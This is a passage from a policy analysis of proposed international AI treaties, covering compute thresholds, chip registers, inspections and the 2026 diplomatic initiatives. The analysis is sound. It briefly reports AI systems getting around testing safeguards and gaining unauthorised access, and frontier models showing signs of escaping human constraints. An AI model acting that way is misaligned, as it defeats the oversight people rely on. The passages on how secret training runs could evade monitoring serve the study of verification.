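| 10^24 | Most allowed for a new model | 4 years | 23 days | 6 hours | 780 |
| 10^25 | Banned | 40 years | 8 months | 2 days | 7,800 |
| 10^26 | Banned | 400 years | 6 years | 23 days | 78,000 |

The 16-chip limit is strict enough for the ban on large new models, since the largest unmonitored cluster would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But it is too loose for the other two limits, because the same cluster could exceed the post-training limit in five months and, in about two weeks, pass the 10^22 FLOP threshold at which inspectors are supposed to step in.

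The coalition would have to monitor anyone with more than one or two H100s to protect the post-training limit equally well. MIRI describes 16 H100s as roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, and estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. A two-chip rule would therefore cover small businesses and keen hobbyists. The drafters evidently accepted that some people could evade the post-training limit rather than require that much surveillance.

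### Counting chips and watching them work

The first check is a register of chips. The earlier draft by If Anyone Builds It gives each member 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and list them. Inspectors can compare the lists with manufacturers' sales records and ask about any missing chips. The register has to cover far more than the famous AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total.

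A register omits small clusters and chips that disappeared before tracking began. Forty-nine separate clusters of 16 H100s would have cost about $25 million in 2025. If their owner could make them work together, they could perform 10^24 operations in a month. The draft therefore forbids members to network small clusters or move chips between sites to avoid monitoring, and MIRI's agreement also restricts research into training across many locations. The register also reveals how much compute each country has and where it is, which would help a rival plan its AI strategy or an air raid.

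Inspectors can test the register on site by counting chips, checking serial numbers and seeing whether a supposedly idle hall is running. They cannot tell from the hardware how it was used before they arrived. The earlier draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in half that time. Occasional visits are therefore a poor way to police how chips are used.

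A member that suspects an undeclared site can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under MIRI's agreement, the council that approves these inspections initially consists of the United States and China and acts unanimously, so either country could apparently block a search of its own territory. The earlier draft gives the decision to a majority of a 15-member council, which makes obstruction harder but would leave a superpower less willing to accept the treaty.

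Inspectors also see buildings, security arrangements and perhaps unrelated military work. This problem helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Keeping AI chips apart from other computers, as the draft recommends, would protect some of these secrets. It would also make the chips easier to disable by force, which the drafters count as an advantage.

Inspectors then have to learn what the chips are doing. Most chips would continue to run existing models for users, so Scher and colleagues would first distinguish that work from training. In large training runs, many chips exchange data constantly, while answering users' requests usually requires less traffic between chips. Inspectors could monitor the connections or limit their capacity. Under MIRI's agreement, a facility has to shut down if nobody can verify what its chips are doing.

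The monitoring would have to be extremely precise. A site with 100,000 H100s performs about 1.6 × 10^27 operations a year at half speed, so a forbidden training run of 10^24 operations would use 0.06% of that capacity. Training can also look like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains a model on the results of its attempts at many tasks, so much of the computing consists of the model answering questions.

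Monitoring chip use exposes more valuable secrets than any other check on hardware. A developer's code and data reveal how it builds its models, and records of use may contain customers' private requests. As a precedent for sharing information this sensitive, MIRI cites the START I treaty of 1991, under which Washington and Moscow exchanged the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. But that data described weapons the two sides already had, while training code could help a rival build a better model.

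### Looking for a project nobody declared

If a government leaves a data centre off the register and keeps inspectors away, other states have to rely on their own intelligence agencies to find it. Satellites can photograph construction and detect heat, and analysts can look for unusual electricity use, shipments and payments. According to MIRI's agreement, agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s.

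That leaves a serious gap, because a site a tenth of that size, with 1,000 H100s, could still reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. Its computers would draw one to two megawatts, as many factories do. Customs and financial records might reveal how it got the chips, but they would be less useful in China, which makes its own.

A government that publishes an intercepted message to prove an accusation may lose the source, but if it keeps the message secret, other members have to take its word. Many will be reluctant to do that after the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the United States and China would each run independent intelligence efforts, so each could check the other's claims. Smaller members without satellites would mostly have to believe one of them.

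Banned research is harder to detect than a data centre, because testing an idea for a better training method may take few chips. MIRI's agreement therefore provides for interviews with researchers and protected channels for whistleblowers. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for authorities to track. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

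Suppose 50 people know about a secret project, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 92%. If only five people know, it falls to 23%. A dictatorship could lower it further by threatening the families of potential whistleblowers. AI could lower it too, because a project needs fewer people if AI does most of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, so relying on whistleblowers may become less effective just as the research becomes more dangerous.

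Interviews can expose commercial secrets and intrude on researchers who have done nothing wrong. Whistleblowers could be in danger if their names became known, and MIRI would require the coalition's technical body to keep those names secret.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which crossing a compute threshold would trigger audits but would not itself be illegal.

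1. National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, set the threshold and revise it as methods improve.
2. A developer that wants to exceed it lets an institute test the model at agreed points during training, with access to some of its inner workings.
3. Auditors, who could be private firms, examine the developer's security and its procedures for managing risk.
4. If the institute finds an unacceptable risk, the developer's government has to make it pause.

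Cloud companies would also have to identify their customers and report how much compute each used. The treaty would ideally cover military projects and would make no exception for an international laboratory such as MAGIC.

Scholefield and colleagues leave it to the institutes to set the threshold at which regulation starts. Other proposals they review set it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. One H100 would reach the lowest threshold in about three weeks, while reaching the highest in a month would take 7,800 of them.

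A developer has less reason to hide under this treaty than under MIRI's, because it may get permission to continue. But auditing is harder, because an institute has to judge whether a model is safe, while an inspector enforcing a ban at 10^24 operations only has to count them. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that these tests are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. A model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology probably cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well might still be little help to a novice. A developer could therefore dispute almost any order to pause.

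The institutes may also have conflicts of interest. Security rules could prevent foreigners from testing a model's inner workings, so other members would have to accept the results of the developer's own government, which might not want to halt its most successful company. The treaty depends on China, which had no official AI safety institute in early 2025, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

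The treaty would suit states that already share secrets, such as Britain and the United States, better than the United States and China. Even close allies can lose access, as Britain did when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute.

### When smaller training runs are enough

All these thresholds assume that dangerous models need a lot of compute to train. Figures from Anthropic's chief science officer weaken this assumption. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent gains in capability.

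Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident outside regulation (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the company's advice more credible.

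This is a bigger problem for lenient thresholds than for strict ones. A law that begins at 10^26 operations would miss most of the year's Claude models. MIRI's ban begins at a hundredth of that, so it would still stop a developer from repeating a run anywhere near 10^26. But the margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly saving, and at that rate a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. If the requirement fell to a tenth each year, it would take two years.

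A secret project would become hard to find even sooner. To match a 10^26 model in a month, it would now need about 78,000 H100s, which an intelligence agency would probably notice. After two years at the slower rate, it would need about 8,700, fewer than the drafters think agencies can reliably find. At the faster rate, the number would fall that low within a year. Many Claude models used considerably less than 10^26, so a project matching one of those could hide earlier still. Such a project would have secretly matched today's models, but it would not have built superintelligence.

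Averages may also understate the danger, because progress can come in jumps. According to one study, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs can also lower loss, so this is not a direct measure of better algorithms, but it does make the historical rate look like a risky basis for a treaty.

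Users of the forum LessWrong argued about what Anthropic's figures mean for treaties. The pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called them really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, since smaller unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous, if they aren't already. Vladimir_Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26. That is a fair point about today's models. It gives a coalition more time, but probably not the decades that MIRI thinks a halt might require, unless the coalition can also stop the research.

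OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train a model with loss below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than training compute, but warns that it misses most of what reinforcement learning adds, and that a limit on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Developers can also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

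A coalition of rivals would also have trouble using loss, because an inspector has to find a model and run it to measure its loss. Chips are easier to detect because they take up space and use electricity. Compute is therefore still useful for deciding which projects to examine, even if it is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

### What inspectors could do now

Scholefield and colleagues rank four groups of verification methods from most to least feasible: customs and financial intelligence, remote sensing such as satellite images, inspections, and controls built into hardware. A coalition could start on the easier methods at once, because chipmakers already know their customers, cloud companies know how much compute they sell, and the largest data centres are hard to hide.

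Checking inside companies has advanced quickly. Anthropic now publishes figures on how it divides its compute, and the outside evaluators it promised in September are to monitor these figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes going further. Each company would log all the work its chips did, classify it by whether it made AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from about two-thirds to a fifth.

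Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company could use undeclared computers or mislabel capabilities research. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be held to about 6%. That would be small enough to confirm a cut from two-thirds to a fifth, but far too large to enforce MIRI's ban. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could hide more than 90 runs of 10^24 operations a year within the error.

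Verifying a ban requires either chips that can reliably report how they have been used or inspectors who are always on site. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant controls on the chips, which would allow more uses and require fewer visits, but they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. In 2025 they thought that controls able to withstand tampering by a capable government were two to five years away, and that fitting them to existing chips could take another year or two.

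MIRI suggests that the United States and China start by tracking their own chips, warning each other before major training runs and testing verification methods together before they negotiate limits. This order is sensible for two countries that distrust each other, but it takes time. If algorithms keep improving at at least the historical rate, then before the new chips are ready, a secret project could match today's frontier with a data centre too small to find. To make a ban hold, a coalition would have to restrict research first, although that is the hardest rule to verify.

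## Which states should start the coalition

A coalition is easier to start among friendly states, because states that already share secrets can inspect one another more easily. But such a coalition may be unable to stop a rival it has left out. MIRI wants the United States and China to start one together. The heads of the leading AI companies want the United States to start with other democracies, and Alex Amadori and colleagues want middle powers to start without the United States or China.

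| Founders | Share of the world's AI compute | First step | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | About 90% | Tracking chips and warning each other of large training runs | Neither government has agreed to stop |
| The United States and other democracies | Up to 85% | Common standards for testing models | China stays outside, and Washington can overrule its partners |
| Middle powers | At most 10% | A treaty that waits for enough members | Both giants can retaliate |

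The shares of compute follow from the estimates in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*.

### The United States and China together

Scher and colleagues put the United States and China first because either could undermine the other's restraint. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. By these estimates, China's participation would make a pause last about four times as long, but a halt lasting decades would need nearly every other country as well. The estimates date from 2025, so the gaps may have changed.

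The first article of the draft by Scher and colleagues commits each member not to build or try to build superintelligence, and to stop anyone within its borders from working towards it. Members must also help other members' reasonable efforts to stop outsiders, or at least not obstruct them. Only members may own or operate chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. An outsider with a large data centre would therefore be in breach of this rule even though it had never agreed to it.

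The council that governs the agreement would start with only the United States and China, but it could later admit states with great power or special leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues want to limit how many governments must approve a change, so that the council can act quickly when the technology changes. Taiwan's chip factories would make it an obvious candidate, but China could presumably block it.

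Scher and colleagues think a coalition with these two leaders could attract nearly every other state. It could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and use economic sanctions if those incentives failed. Under their proposal, the coalition would lift the restrictions only when AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. One sign of this might be a research field with years of success at alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

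They accept that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks. So they suggest starting with chip tracking and warnings, which require governments to give up much less. Arms control has usually grown in stages like this. But a government can complete the early stages without intending to reach the last one, and the early stages alone would not slow anyone's AI development.

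Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI race scenario *AI 2027*, proposes a milder bargain between the same two countries. Under his Plan A, they would verify a slowdown, develop AI openly for roughly a decade and spread its benefits widely. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks world output could still double every year, and he considers the plan the least bad he knows of. Governments that want growth might find it easier to accept than a halt, but it would be harder to police because inspectors would have to judge what pace is too fast.

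### Alliances between enemies

MIRI bases its case that rivals would sign its agreement on wartime alliances, including Churchill's with the Soviet Union. Athens and Sparta, rivals for control of Greece, fought together against Persia. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a decade-long civil war to resist Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq against the Islamic State. MIRI prefers this comparison to nuclear non-proliferation because its agreement would stop the superpowers too, whereas the non-proliferation treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

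These cases show that hatred and ideology need not prevent cooperation. But most of the allies came together after an enemy had attacked or was about to. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany for the first two years of the war, and changed sides only when Germany invaded it. This is discouraging for AI, because MIRI wants the alliance to form before the enemy exists. MIRI replies that the threat will become clearer with time, and hopes this will happen soon enough.

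Wartime allies also asked less of each other than a halt would. The United States sent the Soviet Union trucks and aircraft, which made both of them safer from Germany. A halt would require each state to give up a potential weapon and let the other's inspectors look for cheating. It would also have to last longer than the wartime alliances did. Chinese Nationalist and Communist troops were fighting each other again by 1941, while still at war with Japan, and the Soviet-American alliance broke down soon after Germany's defeat.

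MIRI acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat. A halt would leave the threat in place, since somebody could always restart the work. That should in theory hold the members together, but a successful halt might make the danger easier to forget as years passed without a disaster.

### The United States and other democracies

At the G7 lunch on 17 June 2026, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis asked for an American-led coalition. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on trade in chips, access to models, intelligence, and defence against cyberattacks and bioterrorism, according to a source PYMNTS cited. Sam Altman described a looser international forum where governments could cooperate, agree on testing standards and get impartial analysis of risks. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could take a leading role in standards. The lunch produced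 no binding commitments, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

Amodei had set out the reasoning earlier that month in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted independent testers to examine every powerful model, as regulators examine aircraft, and governments to have the power to block any that fail. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. Democracies would coordinate these rules, share chips with trusted partners and deny them to adversaries. The practical advantage is that most of the leading AI companies and their chip suppliers are already in democracies.

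By July all three executives had published plans for regulation. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the executives agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

On 21 September OpenAI called on the American government to develop "global technical standards for frontier AI" with other countries, building on existing bodies such as its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human help. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would trust the United States to write them. OpenAI's proposal is easier to start than a treaty because technical agencies can compare tests without waiting for legislatures. For the same reason, the standards would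 not bind anyone until a government made them compulsory.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, designed a much tighter partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, its democratic allies and the main Western AI companies would build the largest AI models together. He based the plan on the F-35 fighter, which several allies helped pay for while the American government kept first access to its advanced capabilities. The allies would first agree on a pilot project and commit money to it, then order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since other buyers would already have claimed the current one. If the pilot worked, they would expand it, absorb the remaining Western projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

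Belfield compares an allied project with leaving development to private companies or to one government. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranks it second for security, because more partners mean more possible spies, and last for feasibility. He thinks it would frighten China less than a purely American project, since a president could not easily persuade several allies to join a surprise attack. He rejects a joint project with China as "neither feasible nor desirable" because the technology has too many military uses and the risk of theft is too high.

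The allies would have little formal power. Belfield expects Washington to consult them but make the decisions itself, so their protection would be the right to complain and leave. Leaving is a serious threat only if they have an alternative, and they could build a rival project with Dutch machines, Taiwanese chips, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap French or Scandinavian energy. But Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies would risk losing American protection to join it, or that Britain or France could replace that protection.

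In September 2024, Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within a decade. At that price, even the United States might want help paying for them. He noted that the case for his institutions would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for compute, and they seem to be doing so, judging by Kaplan's figures. The United States would still need its allies' chips, but it may not need their money.

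Leaving China out may also be dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to reach superintelligence first and then either get Beijing to accept its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese regime. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war. This is a strong objection to an allied project to build superintelligence, but a much weaker one to a coalition that only tests models, since China has little reason to attack a testing agency.

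### The case against a closed club

Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute responded to Amodei's essay four days before the G7 lunch. He welcomed the essay's domestic proposals, which would let governments block dangerous models, but thought a closed group of democracies would lack verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need access wherever danger might arise, and a coalition of friendly states gives them access only where trust already exists. States are also more likely to follow rules they helped write.

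Ryan points out that the nuclear age produced alliances but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, which were designed for rivals as well as friends. Amodei uses the nuclear analogy repeatedly but, in Ryan's view, forgets this part of it. His essay mentions developing countries once, as recipients of whatever benefits the coalition chooses to share. Yet a country with few hospitals and weak cyber defences may suffer more from an AI-designed disease or cyberattack than the countries writing the rules.

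Ryan proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification, that the most exposed states help set the standards, and that a body broader than any single coalition have authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. He admits that verification is hard. In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons. Ryan sees this difficulty as a reason to begin early.

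The history can also support Amodei. The United States rejected inspections for biological weapons, so it may also reject a UN body with power over its most valuable companies. A few democracies could have tests running long before the General Assembly agreed on a method, though Amodei treats universal participation as a long-term aim. Ryan is more persuasive about loss of control, because good rules in 20 democracies would not stop a careless project in China. A club could easily meet part of his objection about legitimacy by giving outsiders a say in its tests, without waiting for all of them to join.

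Trust inside the club is not strong either. Days before the lunch, the American order against Anthropic's models had cut off allies along with everyone else. A Brussels researcher said such a cut-off could leave countries "in an extremely vulnerable position" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Although Carney reportedly accepted American leadership on standards, he responded that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", and Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the large companies.

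### Middle powers without either giant

A country such as Canada or South Korea cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop one by itself. Its usual option is what Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager", which is to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower will respect its independence after winning. Even a faithful ally gets nothing from this if the superpower loses control of its AI, and the ally has almost no influence over whether that happens.

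Middle powers also have a reason to hurry. According to an earlier study, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, they will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of the economy.

The coalition could start by checking its own members. Amadori and colleagues intend their treaty to be used with a verification system such as MIRI's. The first members would have relatively few large data centres to inspect, and they could find out which methods work before asking a superpower to accept them. The treaty's trade penalties would begin only after enough states had joined.

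The coalition is most vulnerable to retaliation, since the United States could threaten its members or offer them deals one at a time. Members that expect the group to collapse have a reason to accept an American offer before the terms get worse. Supporters reply that economic measures could at least slow the superpowers' AI programmes while middle powers built up a military deterrent. That might work, but a plan meant to avoid war would then put the coalition in confrontation with a nuclear power that protects many of its members.

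### Bargaining with Washington instead

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought advises middle powers to support the United States but demand a lot in return. He thinks Washington needs their chips, machines and diplomatic support to beat China. In his view, they should insist on the same commercial access to frontier AI as American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces.

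Middle powers would need an alternative in case Washington refused, and Davidson finds only China credible. If China offered access and the United States did not, he thinks middle powers should be willing to sell the chips and machines to China instead. He concedes that this is far outside normal politics. He also suggests quieter ways to gain leverage, such as hosting data centres for American companies in exchange for guaranteed access, or buying large stakes in those companies.

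Later, the allies might demand kill switches that let them destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access. As a last safeguard, they could ask for a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their independence. Davidson points out that this safeguard would hold only if no American government could ever retrain, switch off or replace the system, which would mean permanently handing political and military power to an AI.

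The choice between Davidson's strategy and Amadori's depends largely on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a middle power that bargains with a superpower gets 60 if the superpower keeps control and 0 if it doesn't. If the middle power instead joins a coalition that stops the race, it gets 80. If the coalition fails, the middle power has angered the winner, so it gets only 20 if the winner keeps control and 0 if it doesn't. At a 10% risk of losing control, the coalition is worth joining only if its chance of success is at least about 58%. At a 50% risk, about 29% is enough. Even a 29% chance may be optimistic for a group that has to stop both superpowers.

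A government could use its chips to bargain for both safety rules and access. Davidson thinks middle powers should demand a slowdown if they see the United States heading for total dominance, though he expects it might refuse. But helping the United States to win while asking it to slow down sends a mixed message. And if middle powers carried out the threat to supply China, the race would become closer, which makes it more dangerous in most of the models.

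### What Washington has been willing to accept

Two of the three founding orders need American consent, and President Trump gave their supporters little encouragement in the autumn of 2026. On 13 September, a day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Trump warned against slowing AI down but was not against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). By the next day he had said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (quoted in CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

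At the UN on 22 September, he said that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said America was well ahead of China and would stay ahead, and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". The following day, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for global cooperation (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Altman called for international standards, fast reports of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them.

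Trump agreed to one such channel that same week. On 21 September, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) described an American-Chinese hotline as only a possibility. By 26 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought its working groups could stop problems from escalating.

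The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had started using "super intelligence" for all AI. The Chinese statement said "AI". The White House's name for the talks therefore does not mean that the two countries had begun to negotiate about superintelligence.

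Trump later told CBS that he did not mind guardrails, and Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) described a similar position on 9 November. He had said much the same on 13 September, so this was less of a change than it might seem. His position is fairly consistent if he objects mainly to other countries having authority over American companies. He accepted a voluntary accord with the companies and a telephone line to Beijing, neither of which lets foreigners stop an American project.

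An American-led group that adopted American tests might therefore suit him. He would be much less likely to accept MIRI's council, where China would have a veto, or a treaty written by middle powers. A later president might think differently, but his term runs until January 2029, which is a long time to wait if Amodei is right that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year.

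### What Beijing has said

Chinese officials have sounded more receptive to international rules. On the day of the G7 lunch, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to all countries (Quartz, 2026). During his September visit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, which was more measured than Trump's repeated dismissals of the danger (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

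In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

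This is some encouragement for MIRI, which finds it plausible that one of the two governments will become fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other will have enough doubt to pause. The essay shows that people close to power in China can now discuss extinction openly, but not that the leadership is ready to close a data centre. None of these statements includes an offer to limit Chinese training runs or admit foreign inspectors.

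China also has a motive for supporting rules that is unrelated to the risk of extinction. A state that is behind gains from anything that slows the leader, and an organisation open to all would give China influence that the G7 plan denies it. The Soviet Union similarly wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. An offer to exchange counts of AI chips with the United States would be much better evidence of China's intentions than another speech. It would be fair to apply the same test to the United States, which has more chips.

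### Restraining a giant or regulating a market

A coalition without the United States could still use access to its markets to make American companies meet standards, but this would be a poor way to make them stop developing more capable models. Suppose a company earns a quarter of its profits in the 20 states that signed Finland's call and the rest of the EU, which together produce 25% of world GDP. If those states demand tests that would cost 5% of the company's total profits, it will run the tests to avoid losing the 25%. If they demand that it stop developing more capable models, it may well decide that the future profits from those models are worth more than the 25% and leave those markets.

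Companies can also use a model without selling it. The recursive self-improvement that worries OpenAI would happen inside a laboratory, perhaps months before any European customer saw the result. A coalition could require companies to provide evidence about their internal work before selling anything to its members, which would cover more than a test of the finished product. But a government that considered the work vital to national security could forbid a company to share that evidence.

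To stop an American project against the US government's will, the coalition would need control of the chip supply or the means to attack data centres, and using either would risk retaliation. The same is true of China. Chinese companies also have less to lose from exclusion, because China is building its own chip industry and they give many of their models away. Middle powers can delay either country, but they have no safe way to stop one that is determined to continue.

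A coalition led by the United States could do far more, because American police and courts can stop American companies. But the US government would decide when to restrain them, and under Belfield's partnership the other members could only object or leave. Unless China slowed down too, how long any slowdown could last would depend largely on the American lead. Scher and colleagues estimated that lead at six months in 2025, which would be enough for thorough tests but far less than the decades they think a halt might need.

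Wang Yi's open organisation could become a coalition of China and middle powers if the United States refused to join. Its members would hold at most a quarter of the world's compute, and China would be unlikely to stop its own companies while American ones continued. The members might still agree on tests for models sold in their markets. If those tests differed from the G7's, companies would have to satisfy two sets of rules, and a government that disliked one set could adopt the other.

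A coalition can also start with one group of states and add others later. Amodei and Belfield would both have the democracies seek agreements with their rivals later, and Amadori and colleagues hope that both superpowers will eventually join the middle powers. But the founders' early choices may deter later members. If a democratic coalition denies China chips, China has a reason to make its own, and once it does, the coalition has less to offer it. A coalition of middle powers that had tested MIRI's inspections on its own data centres would be easier for either superpower to join, because neither would be accepting rules that the other had written.

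## How far governments have got

By early December 2026, governments had started or proposed several overlapping groups for advanced AI without first settling who should found a coalition. Most commitments concern testing, incident reports and common standards, and none would stop a company from training a more powerful model.

### The testing network

The oldest group is a network of government institutes that test AI models. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American member, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also dropped "safety" from its name.

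In joint exercises, institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare the results. A model's score can change with the wording of a question, the language, or the software around the model, so two honest institutes can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The comparisons matter because a coalition that requires tests needs its members to trust one another's results.

The network has no treaty or inspectors. Its members can examine only what a developer or government lets them see, as Britain found with Mythos 5.1. Still, it is one of the few groups the United States has belonged to from the start, probably because comparing measurements commits the country to very little.

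### The September call

On 21 September 2026, 20 states and the European Commission's president published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", led by Norway and Finland. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. As of 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, though the statement remained open to them.

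The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three requests, according to the text published by the President of Finland.

1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
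3. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Testing becomes mandatory only when a government passes a law, and none of the signatories promised to pass one. The third request is more ambitious, because a threshold lets states respond to what a system can do before it has hurt anyone. But the signatories did not say where the thresholds should be, and if a developer crossed one, the institution would call a meeting. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, the developer would face an audit and might have to pause.

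Dutch chipmaking machines give the signatories one strong means of pressure, but the call does not mention chips. It also offers expertise to every country, including non-signatories, which is sensible for safety but gives them no reason to join.

### The Paris declaration

Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and many by video. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the first signatories were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral. Four civil-society organisations also supported it, including LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded.

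The list had changed by the next day. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. It also names nine companies and no longer includes Japan's Sakana AI. Five of the first six governments had also signed the September call. Fifteen of the 20 September states, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, were not on the Paris list as of 10 November.

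The signatories made these main promises:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They will also install ways to shut models down, "including during training and internal use".
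- **Warnings.** The signatories will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The shutdown promise is the most concrete. It covers models that a company uses only in its own laboratory, which rules about products on sale would miss. But the declaration does not specify when a developer has to use the shutdown mechanism, so a company could comply by building one and never using it.

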